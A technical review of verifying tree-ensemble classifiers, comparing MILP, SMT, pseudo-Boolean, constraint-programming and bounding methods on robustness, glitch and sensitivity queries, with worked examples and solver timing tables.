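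Newer measurements of the same formulation exist. Cascioli, Devos and colleagues (2024), in *Faster Repeated Evasion Attacks in Tree Ensembles*, ran it with Gurobi on ten two-class datasets, with 10,000 test inputs each. All of their boosted models have 50 trees:

| Dataset | Features | Depth | Learning rate | Minutes for 10,000 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| covtype | 54 | 6 | 0.9 | 7.7 |
| roadsafety | 33 | 6 | 0.5 | 10.3 |
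| prostate | 103 | 4 | 0.5 | 11.8 |
| mnist | 784 | 6 | 0.5 | 20 |
| webspam | 254 | 5 | 0.5 | 23.7 |
| sensorless | 48 | 6 | 0.5 | 27.1 |
| fmnist | 784 | 6 | 0.1 | 78 |
| vehicle | 101 | 6 | 0.1 | 144 |
| miniboone | 51 | 6 | 0.1 | 162 |
| higgs | 33 | 6 | 0.1 | 222 |

The slowest of these models needs about 1.3 seconds per input and the fastest about 0.05 seconds, though both have 50 trees of depth 6 and the slowest has fewer features. The learning rate, however, separates the slower models from the faster ones. All four models with a rate of 0.1 took more than an hour, and the other six took less than half an hour.

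A low learning rate could plausibly lengthen solving times. With a high rate, the first few trees contribute most of the score, so a solver that has fixed their leaves can often bound the rest. With a low rate, many trees contribute similar amounts, and the solver has to fix the leaves of more trees before the sign of the score is certain. But Cascioli and colleagues tuned the rate separately for each dataset, so a low rate may simply be a sign of difficult data. They didn't train models on the same dataset at several rates and time each one, which would settle the question.

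Random forests took longer than boosted models. The researchers had to limit the forests to 25 trees with a maximum depth of 10, and runs on six of the ten datasets still hit a six-hour cap. On the prostate dataset, the solver processed only about 6% of the inputs, at roughly 38 seconds each, compared with 0.07 seconds per input for the boosted model.

The size of the forests may explain this. They can have eight times as many leaves, which makes the MILP much larger. Every tree in a forest also has equal weight in the result, which would slow the solver for the same reason as a low learning rate. The number of leaf combinations doesn't explain the difference, since 25 full trees of depth 10 have 2²⁵⁰ combinations, fewer than the 2³⁰⁰ of 50 full trees of depth 6.

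*On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* also found forests harder, using the open-source solver SCIP on a single core. Its scaling experiment used random forests with 5 to 125 trees and depths from 3 to 9. For each forest, it measured the total solving time needed to find the ε at which an attacker could flip 10% of the correct predictions. The time grew "exponentially or with some large polynomial" in both the depth and the number of trees.

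The study's conclusion describes the growth only as exponential, which the data cannot establish. It reports that using a tenth of the trees cut solving time by a factor of 10 to over 1,000. If solving time grew as a power of the number of trees, the exponent would be between 1 and a little over 3. That is much slower growth than the tenth power in the Z3 measurements, although the two experiments differ in solver, model type and query.

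The same study then compared eight training methods, including standard boosting and standard forests, at a fixed ε for each dataset. Verifying a test set took between 0.1 and 1,000 seconds. Boosted models were generally about ten times faster to verify than forests. But the tuned models had different sizes, and the researchers couldn't say how much of the speed difference came from size alone.

Differences in robustness also complicate the comparison. On a fraud-detection dataset, the standard boosted model kept its correct prediction under attack for only 3% of inputs, compared with 76% for a forest trained to be robust. The solver could therefore stop at a counterexample for nearly every input of the boosted model. Lower robustness can't fully explain why boosted models were faster to verify, because one robust boosting method was at least as robust as the forests on several datasets and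 still often faster to verify.

The most recent scaling data come from *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles* (Naik, Garg and colleagues, 2026), which counts the regions of the input space that are sensitive to chosen features, a harder problem than finding a single counterexample. The experiments covered 3,194 instances on models with 10 to 100 trees and depths from 3 to 6. Fewer than half of the instances finished when the model had more than 400 distinct tests. Even at depth 3, the shallowest depth tried, a model of 100 full trees can have 700 distinct tests.

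### Why models of equal size differ

In a local query, ε affects solving time through the number of thresholds the ε-box crosses. Raising ε from 1 to 5 changed the digit timeout rate very little. With 100 trees of depth 10, it rose from 60% to 62.5%. For each of the three digit models with 20 trees, the share of robust images was the same at ε = 3 and ε = 5. Few thresholds probably lie between those two distances, so pruning leaves nearly the same formula at both. On data with evenly spread values, the same increase in ε could add many more leaves to the formula.

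Cascioli and colleagues measured how much time stronger pruning can save. They identified the features that counterexamples usually change, froze all the others at their original values, and removed the branches that had become unreachable. On their digit model, about 11% of the features remained free, and the time for 10,000 images fell from 20 minutes to 3.2. But failing to find a counterexample in the pruned model doesn't prove that the full model is robust. For 2.1% of the images, the pruned search missed a counterexample that the full search found.

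How close the property is to failing can matter even more than the size of the model. Sato and colleagues retrained their model with different numbers of features, and the version with 15 features happened to satisfy all three of their properties:

| Property | Time to prove it, in seconds |
|---|---|
| The price is always below 10 million | 0.77 |
| A living area of at least 7,000 implies a price of at least 500,000 | 897 |
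| The price is always above 50,000 | 10,366 |

Each row uses the same model, solver and range of inputs, yet the slowest proof took over 13,000 times as long as the fastest. The models with 14 and 16 features violate both of the slower properties, so the 15-feature model probably satisfies them only narrowly. The solver found no violation of the 10 million limit in any version of the model, and a rough bound may be enough to prove that the limit holds.

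The same should apply to local queries. Rough bounds can prove robustness when ε is far below r*, and there are usually many counterexamples to find when ε is far above it. Queries with ε just below r* should be the hardest. A binary search for r* runs into this difficulty because its later steps all test values of ε close to r*.

Proofs also tend to take longer than counterexamples, since the solver must exclude every leaf combination to prove a property but can stop at the first counterexample. The 14- and 15-feature models give a rough comparison. For the property about living area, all 15,431 solver calls on the 14-feature model took 385 seconds in total, so finding the first counterexample took less than that. Proving the property for the 15-feature model took 897 seconds. For the 50,000 limit, the corresponding times are 2,710 and 10,366 seconds.

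The digit results fit this pattern. Between 50 and 100 trees of depth 10, the share of images with a proof fell 38 percentage points, from 53% to 15%, while the share with a counterexample fell 13.5 points. The two ensembles are different models, so some of the change may come from differences in their actual robustness.

Most of this difference between robust and non-robust inputs disappears when the solver searches for the minimal perturbation, because even after finding a counterexample it must prove that no closer one exists. *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* notes that a query at a fixed ε is potentially much easier for this reason.

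### Robustness rates with timeouts

When some queries time out, an experiment no longer gives a single robustness rate. It gives an interval:

share proved robust ≤ true share ≤ share proved robust + share of timeouts.

The lower end assumes that every undecided input has a counterexample, and the upper end assumes that none does. The upper end also equals 100% minus the share with counterexamples. For four of the digit models at ε = 1, the possible ways of reporting the result compare as follows:

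| Model | Timeouts count as failures | Timeouts left out | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 trees, depth 10 | 39.5% | 39.5% | 39.5% |
| 50 trees, depth 10 | 53% | 57.9% | 53% to 61.5% |
| 100 trees, depth 8 | 29% | 49.6% | 29% to 70.5% |
| 100 trees, depth 10 | 15% | 37.5% | 15% to 75% |

The share of images proved robust falls from 53% to 15% when the ensemble grows from 50 to 100 trees of depth 10, but timeouts leave so many images undecided that actual robustness could have increased to 75%. Leaving out the timeouts gives an estimate of 37.5% for 100 trees, which would be right only if undecided images were robust as often as decided ones. If robust images time out more often than non-robust ones, this estimate is too low.

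Some conclusions hold despite the timeouts. Einziger and colleagues observe that deeper models are less robust at similar accuracy. In their comparison, the interval for 100 trees of depth 4 is 53% to 56%, while the models of depth 10 and 20 have exact values of 39.5% and 27.5%. But the intervals for depths 4, 5 and 7 are so close that a difference of a few images could change the order.

They also observe that more accurate models have fewer counterexamples when the depth is fixed. At depth 10, this is certain from 20 to 50 trees, because counterexamples fall from 60.5% to at most 47%. At 100 trees, the observed share is 25%, but the true share could be anything up to 85%.

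Timeouts can make the share of images proved robust rise with ε, although the true share can't, because an image that is robust at ε = 5 is also robust at ε = 3. For 50 trees of depth 8, the proved share rises from 40% at ε = 3 to 42.5% at ε = 5. For 50 trees of depth 10, it rises from 39.6% to 46%, but 39.6% of 200 images isn't a whole number, so that run may have used slightly different images.

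The same logic can narrow the intervals without more solving. For 50 trees of depth 8, the interval at ε = 3 is 40% to 49.5%. If the same images were tested at both distances, those proved robust at ε = 5 are also robust at ε = 3, which raises the lower end to 42.5%. Likewise, any counterexample within distance 3 is also a counterexample at ε = 5. With results for each image, one can combine the proofs and counterexamples from all distances, which may narrow the intervals further.

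These intervals describe only the images in the experiment, and extending them to other images adds sampling error. For 100 trees of depth 10, adding a 95% margin for the sample of 200 images widens the interval from 15–75% to about 10–81%. Einziger and colleagues also took their images from the training set, where a model may be more robust than on new data.

Slow solving can also reduce the number of inputs tested. On their largest models, Chen and colleagues ran the MILP on 50 inputs instead of 500, which makes the standard error of an average about three times as large. In the forest experiments by Cascioli and colleagues, the six-hour cap left up to 94% of the inputs untested. Fewer than 1% of the individual full searches reached the one-minute limit for each search.

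Skipping inputs in this way distorts the results less than timeouts do. If the inputs are in random order, the ones the solver reaches are still a fair sample, though a smaller one. A time limit on each query selectively removes the hard inputs, and adding more inputs does not correct for that.

Timeouts also make average solving times unreliable. If 60% of queries time out at ten minutes, counting each of them as ten minutes gives an average of at least six minutes, but the true average could be far higher. Naik and colleagues use PAR-2, a common score that counts each timeout as twice the time limit, which raises that minimum to twelve minutes. The factor of two is arbitrary, so PAR-2 is useful for ranking methods under the same limit but doesn't estimate the true solving time. The median needs no such assumption if fewer than half of the queries time out. With 60% timeouts, we know only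 that the median exceeds ten minutes.

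## Exact solvers compared on the same models

The Z3 and Gurobi times reported so far come from different models, questions and computers, so they don't show which kind of solver is faster. A few studies run several solvers on the same ensembles. Most of these studies use whole-domain questions about two or three related inputs, which cover a much larger space than local robustness queries.

### Glitches with Gurobi and Z3

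Chandra and colleagues illustrate a glitch, an abrupt jump there and back, with a model that rejects applicants with grades of 8.6 and 8.7 but accepts one with 8.65. Formally, a glitch in feature i consists of three inputs x⁻, x and x⁺ that differ only in that feature, with x⁻ᵢ < xᵢ < x⁺ᵢ. The output at x must lie above both of the others or below both. It is an α-glitch if

min( |f(x) − f(x⁻)|, |f(x) − f(x⁺)| ) / (x⁺ᵢ − x⁻ᵢ) ≥ α,

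so α sets how steep the smaller of the two jumps must be. In a breast-cancer model, the predicted probability of malignancy falls from 0.80 to 0.29 and returns to 0.71 while a measure of dents in the cell outlines rises from 0.0507 to 0.0539. Three oncologists confirmed independently that this is an anomaly.

The tool Vikriti searches for glitches with three copies of the MILP constraints by Kantchelian and colleagues. Its encoding also requires the middle input to get a different class from the outer two. To compare solvers, Chandra and colleagues asked for each feature of 15 models whether it has a glitch with α = 0.001, once as a MILP for Gurobi and once as an SMT formula for Z3. The limit was 5,000 seconds per query. Ten of the models gave these results, with timeouts left out of the averages:

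| Model | Trees | Depth | Gurobi: decided | Gurobi: average seconds | Z3: decided | Z3: average seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 4 | 5 | 8 of 8 | 0.03 | 8 of 8 | 0.43 |
| Diabetes, robust training | 20 | 4 | 8 of 8 | 0.2 | 8 of 8 | 29 |
| Diabetes | 20 | 5 | 8 of 8 | 0.78 | 8 of 8 | 1,149 |
| Breast cancer, second model | 60 | 3 | 22 of 22 | 0.98 | 20 of 21 | 718 |
| ijcnn | 60 | 8 | 22 of 22 | 4.5 | 0 of 22 | – |
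| Web spam | 100 | 8 | 99 of 99 | 393 | 0 of 99 | – |
| Machine failure | 302 | 8 | 16 of 16 | 805 | 0 of 16 | – |
| Heart failure | 700 | 5 | 3 of 3 | 626 | 0 of 3 | – |
| Two-class digits | 1,000 | 4 | 355 of 357 | 216 | 0 of 357 | – |
| Two-class digits, robust training | 1,000 | 5 | 354 of 375 | 2,195 | 0 of 369 | – |

Across all 15 models, Gurobi decided 1,037 of 1,061 queries and Z3 decided 52 of 1,054 (the totals differ because the printed figures for two models don't match). On the four smallest models, where both solvers decided every query, Gurobi was between 14 and about 1,500 times faster.

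These are yes-or-no questions, and the MILP version has a constant objective, so Gurobi's lead can't come from being better at optimisation. One plausible reason is that the formula contains three score equations, and an SMT solver learns little from conflicts in such equations. But Chandra and colleagues give only the MILP encoding in full, so it's hard to judge whether a better SMT formula would have narrowed the gap.

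They also report that Vikriti can handle most cases up to 1,000 trees, depth 8 and hundreds of features within about 1.5 hours. No model they tested had both 1,000 trees and depth 8. The two models with 1,000 trees had depths of 4 and 5, and the models of depth 8 had at most 302 trees. A model with both would be much larger, since a full tree of depth 8 has 255 tests, compared with 31 at depth 5.

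The size of model a solver can handle also depends on the query. When Chandra and colleagues searched for the largest glitch in any feature, Gurobi reached the time limit on five of the 15 models, including both 1,000-tree models and the 302-tree one. A search for glitches close to a given data point took less than a second, even on the 1,000-tree models. That search still uses three copies of the model, so most of the solving time in the first search seems to come from covering the whole domain.

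### Sensitivity with true/false variables

The sensitivity question, which is NP-hard even for stumps, asks whether two inputs that differ only in chosen features can get different classes. Ahmad, Tayal and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity Verification for Additive Decision Tree Ensembles*, add a requirement that both predictions be confident. One input must have a predicted probability of at least 0.5 + p for the positive class, and the other at most 0.5 − p. In terms of scores, this means

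score(x) ≥ δ and score(x′) ≤ −δ, where δ = log( (0.5 + p) / (0.5 − p) ).

In their main experiments p is 0.15, which makes δ about 0.62.

The tool SensPB uses a pseudo-Boolean encoding, in which every constraint is a linear inequality over variables that are either 1 (true) or 0 (false). Each of the two inputs gets one variable per distinct test and one per tree node. The root's variable is true. If a node's variable is true, the variable of the child its test leads to is also true. Further constraints keep the results of tests on the same feature consistent with the order of their thresholds, and make the two inputs agree on every test of a feature that may not change.

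The constraints below are for the two-tree model, where x1 is the feature that may change. They use the same names as the MILP, and a prime marks the second input.

```
p1 → p2,   q1 → q2,   p1′ → p2′,   q1′ → q2′              (ordering)
q1 = q1′,   q2 = q2′                                      (x2 is the same)
−6·A1 − 4·A2 + 2·A3 + 2·B1 − 4·B2 + B3 ≥ 1                (score of x)
−6·A1′ − 4·A2′ + 2·A3′ + 2·B1′ − 4·B2′ + B3′ ≤ −1         (score of x′)
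together with the rules that link tests to nodes
```

The leaf weights are doubled to make them whole numbers, and δ is doubled to 1.24, which rounds to 1. The inputs (5, 4) and (3, 4) satisfy all the constraints. The first reaches leaves A3 and B3, for a doubled score of 3, and the second reaches A2 and B1, for a doubled score of −2, so the model is sensitive to x1.

Real leaf weights have many digits, so SensPB multiplies them by a factor α (unrelated to the α of glitches) and rounds the results up for the input that needs a high score and down for the other. This can only make the constraints easier to satisfy, so an "unsatisfiable" result remains a valid proof. A reported pair, however, may miss the required score by up to (m + 1)/α, where m is the number of trees. Ahmad and colleagues set α to ten times the number of trees, which limits the error to about 0.1. With 100 trees and p =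 0.15, the first input might then have a probability of 0.627 instead of 0.65, but the two inputs would still get different classes.

Changing α had almost no effect on solving time in Ahmad and colleagues' measurements, although they present a smaller α as a way to trade precision for speed. A smaller α gives smaller coefficients, which should make the problem easier to solve, but on a 60-tree model the time stayed between 16 and 22 seconds, with no trend, as α rose from 100 to 1,000,000. The shortest time for any feature of that model is also 16 seconds, so they may have used an easy feature for this test. Raising the required confidence p from 0.2 to 0.4 had a far larger effect, increasing the time from 17 to 1,100 seconds.

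The main baseline is a direct SMT encoding of the same question. The averages below are over the features of each model, with a limit of one hour:

| Model | Trees | Depth | SensPB, seconds | SMT encoding, seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer, robust training | 4 | 5 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Diabetes | 20 | 5 | 5.8 | 57 |
| Cod-rna | 80 | 4 | 8.3 | 106 |
| Two-class digits, robust training | 50 | 6 | 15 | timeout |
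| Synthetic data | 200 | 6 | 16 | timeout |
| ijcnn, robust training | 60 | 8 | 331 | timeout |
| Higgs | 100 | 8 | 1,188 | timeout |

Z3 solved both versions, so the gain comes entirely from the encoding. A dedicated pseudo-Boolean solver performed about as well as Z3. Ahmad and colleagues suggest that the direct encoding hides the problem's knapsack-like structure, which involves very little arithmetic.

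SensPB was also faster than Veritas, a specialised search tool, on the larger models. On the diabetes model, it took 5.9 seconds, compared with 198 seconds for Veritas. The comparison is uneven because Veritas had to find the largest possible difference between two scores, while SensPB could stop at the first pair that met the threshold.

Ahmad and colleagues ran no MILP baseline, reasoning that Veritas had already outperformed the formulation by Kantchelian and colleagues. But that result was for local robustness, which is a different question.

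### A stronger MILP for sensitivity

Varshney and colleagues made the missing comparison in 2026. They returned to MILP mainly because solvers often find pairs of inputs that no real person would match. In a model that predicts income, one such pair describes someone who has never worked but spends 92 hours a week in a transport job. An objective that favors realistic inputs can steer the search away from such pairs, and they considered it hard to add one to the pseudo-Boolean encoding.

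Their tool, SViM, starts with two copies of the constraints by Kantchelian and colleagues and sets the test variables equal across the copies for every feature that must stay fixed. This encoding was slow on its own, so SViM adds to it in three ways.

The first concerns leaves whose path never tests a changeable feature. Either both inputs reach such a leaf or neither does, so SViM sets the two leaf variables equal. The second subtracts one score constraint from the other, which gives

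Σ vᵢ (lᵢ − lᵢ′) ≥ 2δ.

The terms for the unaffected leaves cancel, so the sum only needs to cover the rest. If x2 is the changeable feature in the two-tree model, then A3 and B1 are unaffected and the constraint becomes

−3(A1 − A1′) − 2(A2 − A2′) − 2(B2 − B2′) + 0.5(B3 − B3′) ≥ 2δ.

Two of the six terms disappear here. The sum can become much shorter in a model with hundreds of trees, where a feature may affect only a small share of the leaves. If the sum's largest possible value is below 2δ, the solver needs no search to complete the proof.

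SViM's third addition is an objective, which is to maximise the difference between the two scores. Any valid pair would answer the question, but the objective guides Gurobi's search.

Varshney and colleagues prove that the two new kinds of constraint exclude no valid pair. The proof relies on every leaf variable being 0 or 1. In the LP relaxation, the two copies can divide their weight among the leaves differently even when their test variables agree, and the leaf equalities remove such fractional solutions. In practice, most of the improvement came from the shortened sum. Adding the leaf equalities made little difference when SViM already used the shortened sum.

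The experiments cover 1,290 queries on two-class models with 4 to 800 trees. Each run had one core and a limit of one hour:

| Method | Timeouts | SViM's average speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| SViM | 0 | – |
| Plain MILP | 153 | about 8 times |
| SensPB | 205 | about 5 times |

The averages leave out 187 queries that took less than a second. The required score δ was probably 0.5, 1 or 1.5. The paper describes these values as probability gaps, but a gap of 0.5 or more would require a probability of at least 1.

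The plain MILP was slower than SensPB on average but timed out less often, so neither is clearly better. Varshney and colleagues write that Ahmad and colleagues had already shown the plain MILP to be less efficient than SensPB, but the study by Ahmad and colleagues didn't include a plain MILP.

On multiclass models, SViM was about 15 times faster than the plain MILP on average. It had no timeouts in 538 queries, while the plain MILP had 256. The speedup depends strongly on the model. On a clothing-image model with 100 trees, the average time fell from 5,002 to 68 seconds, with each timeout counted as twice the time limit. On a wine-quality model, the average stayed at about 3.8 seconds.

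The stated maximum model size, "up to 800 trees of depth 8", again combines figures from different models. The models with 800 trees have an average depth of 4 or 5, and the two-class models of depth 8 have 60 trees. No two-class model has more than 22 features.

One version of SViM also reports more realistic inputs. It replaces the score difference in the objective with an estimate of how common the inputs' feature values are. It also excludes regions that contain no training data; Z3 finds these regions beforehand. These two changes reduced the average distance between the reported inputs and the nearest data point from 0.57 to 0.17.

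### Shrinking the formula before the solver runs

Better constraints can help a solver, and so can a smaller problem. Devos, Meert and Davis (2020), in *Verifying Tree Ensembles by Reasoning about Potential Instances*, shrink the problem for any question that can be written as an SMT formula.

Their method first removes every branch that contradicts the question. VeriGB does the same for leaves outside the ε-box, but this method works with any restriction. For example, if the question concerns men aged 32 or older, it removes the branch for "age below 23". To test a branch, the method checks whether the conditions on its path are compatible with the question. This check is usually a far smaller problem than the full query because it leaves out the trees' outputs.

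If the solver still can't answer within a time limit, the method splits the input domain in two, using the test in the ensemble that makes the most leaves unreachable across the two halves. It then prunes and solves each half, splitting again if necessary. It can solve the halves in parallel, and an unfinished run still yields answers for some parts of the domain.

The two-tree example at ε = 1.5 shows why splitting helps. Adding up the highest weights gives +2 for the whole box, which proves nothing, but a split at x1 = 5 changes that:

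| Half | Leaves left in tree A | Leaves left in tree B | Highest possible sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 < 5 | A1 (−3), A2 (−2) | B1 (+1), B2 (−2) | −1 |
| x1 ≥ 5 | A3 (+1) | B2 (−2) | −1 |

Both sums are negative, so the model is robust and no further search is needed. A MILP solver does something similar when it branches on a test variable.

Devos and colleagues compared the plain encoding, pruning alone, and pruning with splitting on two sets of 50 queries. No model had more than 50 boosting rounds. For the digit queries, which were local, pruning removed about 80% of roughly 5,000 leaves, and the solver could then answer them easily without splitting.

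The other set used a model that predicts a YouTube video's views from the words in its title and description. The query fixed eight words and tested whether adding one more could change the prediction a hundredfold. This restricts the inputs much less, so pruning can remove less. Only the full method, with splitting, answered every query in time. Devos and colleagues plot the individual times but give no average speed-up.

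Their method can still fail to give an answer near the point where the answer changes. On a 30-tree income model, they searched for two people who differ only in sex and get opposite predictions, each with a probability of at least p. The solver found such pairs up to p = 0.8 and proved that none exist above 0.85. Between those values, it gave no answer within 20 minutes. This supports the earlier explanation that queries are hardest when a property barely holds or barely fails.

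### Minimal perturbations with four kinds of solver

The comparison closest to robustness comes from research on counterfactual explanations. A counterfactual explanation is the smallest change to an input that would produce a desired prediction, such as loan approval. For a two-class model with no further restrictions, its size equals that of the minimal perturbation.

Khouna, Emine and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Counterfactual Search in Tree Ensembles*, ran four approaches to this problem on the same ensembles, mostly under the L1 distance:

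- **MILP.** OCEAN, a formulation for Gurobi with variables for the feature changes, the paths and the scores.
- **Constraint programming.** CPCF, a new formulation for Google's CP-SAT solver. Each numerical feature has one whole-number variable, which gives the interval between thresholds that contains it. The solver repeatedly removes values that the constraints rule out.
- **MaxSAT.** A purely true/false encoding in which some clauses must hold and others have a price. Crossing a threshold violates a priced clause, and the solver minimises the total price.
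- **SMT.** MACE, an older tool that uses Z3 to answer a series of yes-or-no queries about the distance.

The standard test used 100 trees of depth at most 5, ten datasets and 2,500 queries for each type of ensemble. Each query could use eight threads and run for up to 900 seconds. The measured time includes building the solver's model, which most earlier studies left out.

CPCF was the fastest overall. On random forests that average their trees' outputs, its median time per dataset ranged from 1.4 to 11.6 seconds, compared with 5.8 to 61.9 seconds for OCEAN. Much of this difference comes from building the model, since the two had very similar search times. Someone who checks thousands of inputs against one ensemble could build the model just once, which would remove much of CPCF's advantage. Both approaches solved more than 99% of the queries.

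The SMT approach was far behind. It was the fastest in only one of 3,380 comparisons, and it doesn't support boosted models at all.

MaxSAT was the fastest method on forests that vote but did badly on forests that average. Khouna and colleagues had made the voting forests from the averaging ones by replacing the numbers in each leaf with a single vote. The trees were otherwise identical, so the type of leaf weight alone changed which solver was best. MaxSAT uses true/false variables, and adding numbers with many digits this way requires a much larger formula than counting votes.

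The size of that effect may depend on how precisely the scores are rounded. Khouna and colleagues multiply them by 10⁹ before rounding, whereas SensPB would use a factor of 1,000 for an ensemble of this size. MaxSAT might do better on averaging forests with coarser rounding, but this would introduce small errors near the class boundary.

### Is MILP ahead of SMT?

Gurobi outperformed Z3 running an SMT encoding by a wide margin in every direct comparison. Its lead extends beyond optimisation to yes-or-no problems such as the glitch queries. For whole-domain questions about ensembles with more than a few dozen trees, MILP is the safer first choice, and CP-SAT is worth trying too.

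These results don't rule out logical search for tree ensembles. Z3 became at least ten times faster on several models when SensPB replaced the real variables with true/false ones, making it about as fast as a plain MILP. SViM was five times faster than SensPB, but that compares an improved encoding with an unimproved one. SViM's leaf equalities and shortened sum are linear constraints over 0/1 variables, so SensPB could use them too, but Varshney and colleagues didn't test this.

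Encodings matter just as much within MILP. Parmentier and Vidal (2021), in *Optimal Counterfactual Explanations in Tree Ensembles*, report that OCEAN needs orders of magnitude less computation than earlier mathematical programs for the same task. Under the Euclidean distance, however, OCEAN becomes a quadratic program, and CPCF's lead over it grows, especially on datasets with many numerical features. The older formulation by Kantchelian and colleagues avoids this weakness, so the problem lies in OCEAN's encoding rather than in MILP.

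The solvers' settings add further uncertainty. All the MILP results come from Gurobi and nearly all the SMT results come from Z3, so we can't tell whether differences come from the methods or the programs. Khouna and colleagues give version numbers for Gurobi and CP-SAT but not for Z3. They allowed eight threads, while Z3 normally uses only one. Chandra and colleagues don't state how many threads they used. Extra threads could explain a factor of about eight, but hardly one of 1,500.

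Khouna and colleagues tightened the tolerances of Gurobi, the MILP solver, from the defaults to 10⁻⁹ so that its answers would be as precise as those of the other solvers. This may have slowed it down.

Large sums probably explain part of MILP's lead. The MaxSAT results support this, since the true/false encoding lost its advantage once votes were numerical. But SensPB handles numerical weights with true/false variables and does fairly well, so sums can't be the whole explanation.

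None of these studies runs an SMT solver and a MILP solver on the same local robustness queries at a fixed ε, the case that should suit SMT best. The available times still favour MILP. In Devos and colleagues' 2020 study, each digit query took 10 to 45 seconds on a model with 50 boosting rounds, even with pruning. Cascioli and colleagues' 2024 runs with Gurobi averaged 0.12 seconds per image, also with 50 trees. However, their digit model had two classes instead of ten, and the computers and distances were different. A fair test would run both solvers on the same pruned queries, with one thread each.

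## Faster verification through bounds or restricted models

Each leaf of a decision tree corresponds to a box in input space. SMT and MILP solvers make little use of this fact because they accept any linear constraints, but methods designed for tree ensembles use it to run faster. On one large model, such a method took about a second per input, while a MILP solver took over an hour. However, most of these methods can leave a query undecided, and the fastest works only on models with specially spaced thresholds.

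### Adding up each tree's highest leaf

The simplest bound treats the trees as if they had no features in common. For an input whose original class is negative, it is

highest score in the ε-box ≤ M₁ + M₂ + … + Mᵣ,

where Mₖ is the highest weight among the leaves of tree k whose boxes meet the ε-box. If the sum is negative, the model is robust. One pass through each tree is enough to compute it, so the time is proportional to the number of nodes.

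In the two-tree example at ε = 1.5, the sum is +2. This is a false alarm, because leaves A3 and B1 are incompatible and the true maximum is −1. The sum is negative for any ε below 1, so a binary search with this bound would guarantee a distance of 1, half the true r* of 2.

With hundreds of trees the bound can be much looser, because it adds up the most favourable leaf value from every tree, even if no single input can reach all of those leaves. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani proposed a bound of this kind in 2019, and Chen and colleagues describe it as a special case of their method.

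### Merging trees into groups

Their multi-level algorithm divides the trees into small groups, for example of two to four. Within each group, it lists every feasible leaf combination in the ε-box and finds the one with the highest total weight. Adding these highest totals across groups gives the new bound. This prevents false alarms caused by conflicts between trees in the same group, but not those caused by conflicts between groups.

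The boxes of a feasible combination overlap in a smaller box, so each combination behaves like a leaf of one larger tree. The algorithm can therefore merge the groups in the same way, level by level. With groups of size T, each group covers Tᴸ trees after L levels. Once a single group covers the whole ensemble, the bound equals the true maximum.

For the two-tree model, one merge is enough and gives −1. A third tree shows what happens when the algorithm stops early:

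```
Tree C
x1 < 3.5 ?
├── true:  0                  (leaf C1)
└── false: x1 < 5 ?
           ├── true:  +2      (leaf C2)
           └── false: 0       (leaf C3)
```

The input (4, 2) now has a score of −5 + 2 = −3, which is still negative. The bound at ε = 1.5 depends on which trees the algorithm has merged:

| Merged trees | Calculation | Bound |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 + 1 + 2 | +4 |
| B and C | 1 + 1 | +2 |
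| A and B | −1 + 2 | +1 |
| All three | −1 | −1 |

The best combinations of A and B require x1 to be below 3.5 or at least 5, while C2 requires a value in between. Only the full merge reveals this conflict and proves robustness. The choice of groups also matters, since merging A with B helps more than merging B with C.

Each level usually takes far more computation than the one before, because the algorithm may have to compare every combination in one group with every combination in the next. Chen and colleagues therefore stop after a few levels. On a robustly trained model for HIGGS, a particle-physics dataset, they stopped after merging 300 trees into 75 groups of four.

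They also tried a tighter way to add up the groups, which requires each group's combination to be compatible with the next group's. Even without merging, this lowers the bound for the three-tree model from +4 to +1. The bound cannot reach −1 because A3 is compatible with B2 and B2 with C2, and the method never compares A3 with C2. On the standard HIGGS model, the refinement raised the guaranteed distance from 79% to 82% of the true r*, but increased the time per input from 1.3 to 22 seconds.

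The algorithm accepts any box of inputs, not just an ε-box. For example, one can let a single pixel take any value and fix all the others. If the bound shows that the class can't change, the pixel is irrelevant to that prediction, which ordinary feature-importance scores don't guarantee.

### Merging, MILP and the LP relaxation

Chen and colleagues compared three ways to compute or bound r* on boosted models: the exact MILP by Kantchelian and colleagues, its LP relaxation, and the multi-level algorithm. These results are for eight of the nine datasets, under standard training. Times are averages per input, and each percentage is the average bound divided by the average r*.

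| Dataset | MILP time | LP relaxation: time | LP relaxation: bound | Merging: time | Merging: bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.012 s | 0.009 s | 30% | 0.001 s | 99% |
| Diabetes | 0.061 s | 0.026 s | 31% | 0.018 s | 86% |
| Two-class digits | 23 s | 11.6 s | 28% | 0.59 s | 81% |
| Web spam | 47 s | 40 s | 26% | 0.40 s | 66% |
| Covertype (forest types) | 355 s | 154 s | 18% | 3.4 s | 79% |
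| Digits | 367 s | 332 s | 27% | 5.14 s | 100% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing images) | 1,150 s | 898 s | 21% | 11.8 s | 86% |
| HIGGS | 68 min | 50 min | 13% | 1.29 s | 79% |

On HIGGS, merging was over 3,000 times faster than the MILP, and its lower bound was 79% of the exact distance. The smallest speedup was 3.4 times, on the diabetes model, where the MILP already took only 0.06 seconds.

The percentages in the last four rows are approximate, because their MILP averages cover 50 inputs instead of 500. Web spam has the lowest ratio, but some of the shortfall could come from the ten-step binary search, which may be too coarse for that model's small r*.

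The LP relaxation was slow and its bounds were loose. It took 43% to 90% as long as the MILP and guaranteed less than a third of the true distance, r*. On the robustly trained HIGGS model, it took 54 minutes, compared with 59 for the MILP, and its bound was about 4% of r*. Solving one very large linear program probably accounts for much of the MILP's time on such models, so dropping the whole-number restriction saves little.

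The weakness of the bounds may depend on the objective, though. Chen and colleagues relaxed the program that minimises distance, which gives 0.8 on the two-tree model, where the true distance is 2. The relaxation that maximises the score at a fixed ε is much tighter there. It proves robustness for every ε below 2, so a binary search with it would find the exact answer. Chen and colleagues didn't test this version, which might give better bounds on real models too. It would still be slow, because each step of the search would require solving another large linear program.

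### Extending the most promising combination

*Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles* (Devos, Meert and Davis, 2020) describes three weaknesses of merging. First, it takes only a few large steps. Merging 100 trees in groups of two needs at most seven levels, and the algorithm usually stalls long before the last. Second, it uses much of its computation on merges that don't improve the bound. Third, it produces no counterexample unless it finishes.

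Their tool, Veritas, builds leaf combinations one leaf at a time. For each partial combination, it computes an upper bound on the score by adding two numbers:

- the total weight of the leaves chosen so far;
- for every remaining tree, the highest weight among the leaves whose boxes overlap the common box of the chosen leaves.

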